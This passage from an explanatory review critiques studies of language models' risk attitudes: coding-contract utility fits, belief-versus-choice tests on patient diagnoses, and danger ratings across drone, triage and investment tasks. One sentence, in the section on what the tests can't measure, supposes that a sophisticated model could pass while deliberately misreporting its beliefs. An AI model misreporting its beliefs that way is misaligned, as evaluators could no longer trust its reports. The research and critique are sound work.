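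| GPT 4.5 and the other Claude Sonnet models | Fell | Stayed above 50% | Rose greatly |

More capable models tended to learn more from experience, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. AUROC improved slightly for most models and got worse for several of the smaller ones. No model's mean stated confidence fell to 50%, the share of solvable tasks.

### From cutoffs to a utility function

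In an appendix, Barkan and colleagues use the same decisions to work out how much each model values money. They sort the decisions by the model's profit so far, w, which ranges from −$8 to +$8. At each value of w, they look for the cutoff in stated probability that best separates the contracts the model accepted from those it declined.

Call that cutoff p. A model that states exactly p should be indifferent between taking the contract, which leads to w + 1 or w − 1, and staying at w. This gives

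p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w),

which rearranges to

[u(w + 1) − u(w)] / [u(w) − u(w − 1)] = (1 − p) / p.

The left side compares the value of the next dollar with the value of the last one. With a cutoff of 80%, the next dollar is worth 0.2/0.8, or a quarter, as much. The researchers set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, which only fixes the scale, and calculate the other values one at a time. If the cutoff is 80% at every level of profit, the result is:

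| Profit | −$2 | −$1 | $0 | $1 | $2 | $3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | −20 | −4 | 0 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.31 |

They then calculate risk aversion as −u″/u′, the rate at which the value of an extra dollar falls as profit grows. If we estimate the slopes from neighbouring points in the usual way, this comes to 4p − 2, where p is the cutoff, which gives 0 for a cutoff of 50% and 1.2 for 80%.

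Barkan and colleagues report that a single cutoff at each level of profit predicts nearly all of each model's decisions. They also find that every model's utility rises with profit and that its risk aversion is positive at every level. They conclude that the models are risk-averse and choose roughly rationally given their own estimates, but that those estimates are too high, which reduces their profits.

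Part of this conclusion follows from the method. The ratio (1 − p)/p is positive for any cutoff between 0 and 1, so each extra dollar always adds some utility. Rising utility is therefore no evidence of rationality. The evidence for rational choice is that the models kept to their cutoffs. "Risk-averse" means only that a cutoff was above 50%.

### How strong the evidence for a cutoff is

A model can closely match a cutoff rule just by accepting nearly every contract. If it accepts 95% of its contracts, a cutoff of zero correctly predicts 95% of its decisions. The data then provide little evidence of where the true cutoff lies, so the risk aversion calculated from it is unreliable.

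Some levels of profit also have very few decisions. A model can reach −$8 before the ninth contract only by accepting and failing eight times in a row, which can happen in just 2 of the 512 sequences. Barkan and colleagues fit a separate cutoff at each level and weight all levels equally in the average. A level with one decision, which some cutoff always fits perfectly, therefore counts as much as a level with hundreds.

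The model also writes its decision immediately after its probability. It may choose "NO" because it has just written 40%, or write 40% because it is about to refuse. In either case the probability and the decision would agree, but this wouldn't show that the model would act on that probability elsewhere.

Most importantly, the payoffs never change. A model that always accepts when its stated confidence is above 80% would pass this test even if it kept the same cutoff whatever the stakes. The result is therefore compatible with RiskEval, where larger penalties hardly changed models' behaviour.

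### What the estimate of risk aversion contains

As the previous section explained, a cutoff of 80% indicates risk aversion only if the model believes the 80% it states. Barkan and colleagues acknowledge that stated confidence may differ from the confidence that guides decisions, but respond that stated confidence predicts decisions well. However, a cutoff would predict decisions just as well if the model's belief were 60% whenever it stated 80%, as long as higher stated confidence still meant higher belief. Accurate prediction therefore shows that the stated numbers are in a useful order, but not that they are at the right level.

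The models were probably overconfident, since their average stated confidence stayed above 50%. If they acted on beliefs closer to the truth, the method overstates their risk aversion. For example, if a model stated 80% but acted on a belief of 65%, the estimate would drop from 1.2 to 0.6. If the models acted on higher probabilities than they stated, the method understates their risk aversion.

The system prompt creates a separate problem. It told the models to maximise profit, which implies a cutoff of 50%, but it also told them to "decline any contract on which you're not confident you can succeed", warned that some contracts were very challenging, and said that past failures were a sign of overconfidence. A model that takes "confident" to mean at least 80% sure will have a cutoff of 80% even if it has no dislike of risk, so this instruction pushes the estimate up.

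The fitted utilities also have implications that are hard to accept. With a cutoff of 80% throughout, u(8) is 1.33 and u(−1) is −4, so the model should refuse a 70% chance of winning $8 against a 30% chance of losing $1 (0.7 × 1.33 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.27), even though this bet gains $5.30 on average. The models were not offered this bet, but a model that accepted it would show that its cutoff did not come from a steeply curved utility function.

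Barkan and colleagues found that most models had roughly constant risk aversion at −$2 and above, and less risk aversion below −$2. They compare this with prospect theory, a theory of human choice in which people take more risks when they are losing. Selection could produce the same pattern, because a conversation reaches −$4 only if the model keeps accepting contracts and failing. The decisions at −$4 therefore come disproportionately from conversations in which the model happened to apply a low cutoff, so the method finds a low cutoff there.

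The calculation also treats each contract as if it were the last. A rational model might accept a doubtful contract early on to learn about its own ability, which it can't do by declining. That would lower the early cutoffs and make the model look less risk-averse than it is, so the errors don't all bias the estimate in the same direction.

The learning results also fit two readings. Claude Sonnet 3.5 went from accepting most contracts to accepting about half, while its stated confidence fell only a little. Barkan and colleagues take the large drop in acceptances as a sign of high risk aversion, because many of the model's estimates must have fallen below a high cutoff. On this reading, its beliefs are still badly wrong, and caution protects it from acting on them. But the model may instead have learned from its failures that it succeeds half the time and begun to act on that, while still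 stating numbers that were too high. In that case, its beliefs improved more than its stated confidence did.

### Two tests that leave the utility function open

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (February 2026) looks for mismatches between belief and choice that almost no utility function could explain, rather than estimating such a function.

In one study, researchers gave models short descriptions of patients. They asked in one conversation for the probability that the patient had a certain condition, and in another for a decision to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. Because the conversations were separate, the model couldn't adjust its decision to match a probability it had just written. The cases concerned heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants, with 200 cases for each condition and five repetitions of each. The models were GPT-5 with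 minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek R1, and Llama 4 Scout, a smaller open model.

The first test asks whether a decision contains information about the patient that the stated probability left out. Here is an invented example with 100 patients to whom a model gives the same 30% chance of being ill:

| Decision | Patients | Ill | Share ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| Rule out | 60 | 10 | 17% |

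Thirty of the 100 are ill, so the stated 30% is perfectly calibrated. Yet the model picks out the patients who are more likely to be ill, so it must be using information that the 30% doesn't reflect.

Risk attitude can't explain this. A model that is more averse to missing an illness will diagnose more of the patients it gives a 30% chance of being ill, and a less averse model will diagnose fewer, but neither attitude helps it pick out the patients who are ill. Random choices don't help either. The researchers prove that the same holds for an agent with loss aversion or probability weighting, as long as the patient affects its choices only through its belief about whether the patient is ill. If a model's stated probability were its real belief, then among patients with the same stated probability, its decisions should be unrelated to who is ill.

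A model that ignored its beliefs and flipped a coin would pass that test, so the researchers add another. As the stated probability of illness rises, the model's choices should move towards actions that are better when the patient is ill. With two actions, the share of diagnoses should never fall. With three, it isn't obvious where deferring belongs in the order, so the researchers sort the cases into five groups by stated probability and search for a score between 0 and 1 for each action, such that the average score rises from each group to the next.

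Suppose ruling out scores 0, deferring 0.5 and diagnosing 1. If the model rules out 80% of the patients in the lowest group and defers on the rest, the group averages 0.10. If it rules out 40% in the next group, defers on 40% and diagnoses 20%, that group averages 0.40, which is a step of 0.30. The researchers choose the scores that make the smallest step as large as possible, and report that step. If it is negative, no choice of scores makes the average rise from each group to the next.

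### How large the violations are

Every model failed the information test on every condition. In all 16 combinations, the model's decisions had a statistically significant link to illness even after accounting for its stated probability. To measure how much the decisions added, the researchers trained a program to predict who was ill from the stated probability alone, and then from the probability and the decision together. The table gives the average reduction in squared prediction error from adding the decision, along with the average smallest step from the ordering test.

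| Model | Reduction in error | 95% interval | Smallest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 1.3% to 8.5% | 0.063 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | −4.8% to 15.1% | 0.112 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | −1.2% to 13.5% | 0.052 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1% to 24.3% | 0.074 |

The researchers describe the discrepancies as small for the strongest models, which is fair on average but not for every condition. On heart disease, the decision reduced the error by 22% for DeepSeek R1 and 18% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, both more than Llama's 15%. Llama's average is high largely because of diabetes, where the reduction was about 30% for Llama and below 1% for the other models.

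Choices mostly moved in the right order. In nine of the 16 combinations, the smallest step was clearly positive. In six, including all four for diabetes, it couldn't be distinguished from zero. Only Llama on fever clearly broke the order, and by a tiny amount (its smallest step was −0.011). The size of a positive step doesn't measure rationality, because a model that switches sharply from ruling out to diagnosing at one probability may barely change its choices elsewhere, which makes its smallest step very small.

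Noise could account for some of the failures on the information test. When the researchers repeated a question, the stated probability typically varied by about 10 percentage points. A model might consistently act as if one patient had a 70% chance of illness and another a 50% chance, but happen to state 60% for both. If it diagnosed the first and not the second, its decisions would contain information missing from the stated probabilities, simply because its reports were imprecise. Averaging the five reports for each patient before running the test would reduce this effect.

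However, noise does not explain Llama's diabetes results well. Its stated probabilities for diabetes varied by only 4 points, less than any other model's for any condition, yet its decisions added the most information.

Correcting the calibration doesn't help. The researchers adjusted the stated probabilities to match how often patients were ill, without reordering them, and every combination still failed. The estimated link between decisions and illness grew in 15 of the 16 combinations. This makes sense because such an adjustment can merge neighbouring values but can't add the missing information.

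They also tested whether the reports changed when one version of the prompt told models that their probabilities would be scored with a squared-error rule, which rewards honesty. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, the reports changed no more than they did between repetitions of the same prompt. Llama's changed by about 22 points, compared with 10 points between repetitions. Like Fang and colleagues' comparison of two rules, this result gives little reason to think that describing a payment rule changes what a capable model reports.

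### What the two tests can't measure

The researchers prove that if nothing is known about the utility function, these two conditions are all that can be tested from outside within a single decision task. If a model passes both, some near-rational agent with the stated beliefs would behave the same way. This doesn't prove that the model has those beliefs, and the researchers note that a sophisticated model could pass while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

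A model can pass with false reports more simply, by distorting them consistently. Suppose it states 80% whenever it acts on 60%, and distorts its other beliefs in a similarly regular way. Patients with the same stated probability still have the same operative belief, and the reports are still in the right order, so the information and ordering tests give the same results as they would for accurate reports. The tests can therefore detect a report that omits something, but not one that is consistently too high.

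That limits their use for measuring risk attitude. If a model diagnoses more often as its stated probability rises, we still can't tell whether its cutoff is cautious, because the cutoff depends on the level of its belief. The study doesn't need the main assumption of Barkan and colleagues because it doesn't try to answer the question that required it.

The beliefs in these tests also concern patients, not the model's own answers. The same tests would work on coding contracts. A researcher could ask for the probability and the decision in separate conversations, then check whether accepted contracts succeed more often than declined ones with the same stated confidence. The outcome of every contract is known because the models attempted all the tasks beforehand.

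### Danger ratings in three kinds of task

Sun and colleagues ask whether a model that is cautious in one domain is also cautious in others, which tests with money alone can't show. In July 2026 they reported on six models and 100 people, each of whom completed three tasks.

| Task | Stated risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Steering a drone through walls and hidden wind | Danger of the environment, 0 to 100 | How much it moved up or down compared with forward |
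| Assessing an emergency patient | Risk to the patient, 0 to 100 | Urgency level, 1 to 5 |
| Investing in three assets | Risk of the market, 0 to 100 | Share put in the most volatile asset |

The researchers sorted the decisions in each task into five categories, from most cautious to most aggressive. For each model, they fitted an ordered logistic regression, which estimates how likely each category is at each level of stated risk. They averaged the expected category over all levels from 0 to 100 and treated the result, a number between 1 and 5, as the model's risk attitude. A model with a higher number takes bolder decisions at the same stated risk. The slope of the fitted curve measures how strongly the model's decisions respond to stated risk.

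The table lists the models from the most cautious to the most aggressive:

| Position | Drone task | Patient and investment tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Most cautious | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Grok 4 |
| Second | DeepSeek V3.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Third | Gemini 3 Pro | DeepSeek V3.2 |
| Fourth | Qwen3 Max | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Fifth | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3 Max |
| Most aggressive | Grok 4 | GPT-5.2 |

The six models rank in the same order in the patient and investment tasks (rank correlation 1.00, p = 0.003). The correlation between the drone task and either of the others is only 0.33 (p = 0.469), because Grok 4 goes from the most cautious model to the most aggressive. The other five models have the same order in all three tasks.

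Sun and colleagues measure the agreement between rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings match and 0 when there is no agreement. Without Grok 4, they report a W of 1.00 (p = 0.017). With all six models, W is 0.62 and the p-value is about 0.10 by the same approximation. They dropped Grok 4 after seeing its ranks, so their p-value is not a fair test.

Even so, luck is an unlikely explanation. If the ranks were random, the chance that five given models would have the same order in all three tasks would be 1 in 14,400. The researchers could have dropped any of the six models, so the chance that at least one choice would leave a perfect match is at most 1 in 2,400. Something about these five models is stable across tasks. But one of the six models reversed its position completely, so nobody can safely infer a new model's caution in one domain from its caution in another. The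 slopes didn't keep even roughly the same order across tasks.

### Whether a danger rating is a belief

The stable order may come from the ratings rather than the decisions. Suppose two models both assign a patient to urgency level 3, but one rates the risk at 40 and the other at 70. The regression treats the second as bolder because it made the same decision at a higher stated risk. The second model may be bolder, or it may assess the patient the same way and just use larger numbers. That habit would probably appear in all three tasks, making the model look consistently aggressive even if it were no more willing to take risks.

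Unlike a probability, a danger rating of 70 has no definite meaning, so researchers cannot check it against outcomes to decide whether it was too high.

The ratings can also vary for the same situation. When the researchers repeated identical conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same drone rating every time, but the standard deviation of the ratings was 52% of the mean for Qwen3 Max and 24% for Grok 4. This random variation flattens the fitted curve, because the same situation appears at many levels of stated risk. The flattening can change the average used to calculate the ranks. Grok 4's decisions about patients also varied at similar ratings, and it chose its most common urgency level only 66% of the time.

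The drone ratings have a worse problem because the models gave them after the flight. The prompt showed each model its collisions, its remaining battery and how the flight ended, then asked how dangerous the environment had been. A model that flies recklessly hits more walls and may therefore rate the environment as more dangerous. Its recklessness would then have caused the rating, but the regression treats the rating as the belief that led to the decisions. During the flight, the models also reported a number that the prompt described as a risk estimate, but the researchers interpreted it as an estimate of the wind.

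It is doubtful whether the drone decisions measure caution. The researchers count moves up and down as corrections for drift and moves to the right as progress. But the wind pushes the drone left or right along its row, and moving up or down can't undo that. Moving up or down can take the drone round a wall, so the measure may depend more on how a model deals with obstacles than on its caution. This makes Grok 4's reversal hard to interpret and the agreement among the other five models more puzzling.

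In the other tasks, the stated risk and the decision are very close in meaning. Urgency level 2 is defined as a "high-risk situation requiring rapid attention", so a model that rates a patient's risk at 85 and then assigns level 2 may only be restating its rating on another scale. In the investment task, as in the coding contracts, the model gave its rating and its decision in the same reply, so it could have adjusted one to fit the other.

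Sun and colleagues also conclude that models cover a narrower range of risk attitudes than people do, and they suggest that training on human feedback pulls models towards an average. But some of this difference would appear even if models varied as much as people, because the study compares six models with 100 people. If attitudes follow a bell curve, the gap between the most cautious and the boldest of six people drawn at random would be about half as wide as the gap among all 100. Each model also completed 100 trials, while a person had at most 15 minutes per task and probably completed fewer, which would make the estimates for people noisier and more spread out.

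Because the trial data are public, a researcher could compare the five models' decisions under the same simulated conditions without using their ratings. If the models kept their order, differences in how they use the rating scale couldn't be responsible. The order could still reflect differences in how dangerous the models believed the conditions to be.

### What each study assumes

| Study | Assumption | What it supports | What it leaves open |
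|---|---|---|---|
| Barkan and colleagues | Stated confidence is the operative belief, and the prompt doesn't set the cutoff | Decisions follow stated confidence when the payoffs are fixed | Whether a high cutoff comes from risk aversion |
| *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* | Choices depend on the case only through the model's belief, apart from noise | Stated probabilities omit some information that affects decisions | The level of the belief, and so the risk attitude |
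| Sun and colleagues | Every model means the same thing by a given danger rating | Five of six models keep their order across three tasks | Whether the order reflects risk attitude or use of the scale |

All three studies lack a choice where the researcher knows what the model believes. Barkan and colleagues could add one by offering bets on random draws with stated odds, as in the worked protocol of the previous section, under the same system prompt as the coding contracts. Repeating both the draws and the contracts without the prompt's sentence about declining unless confident would show how much of the caution came from that sentence.
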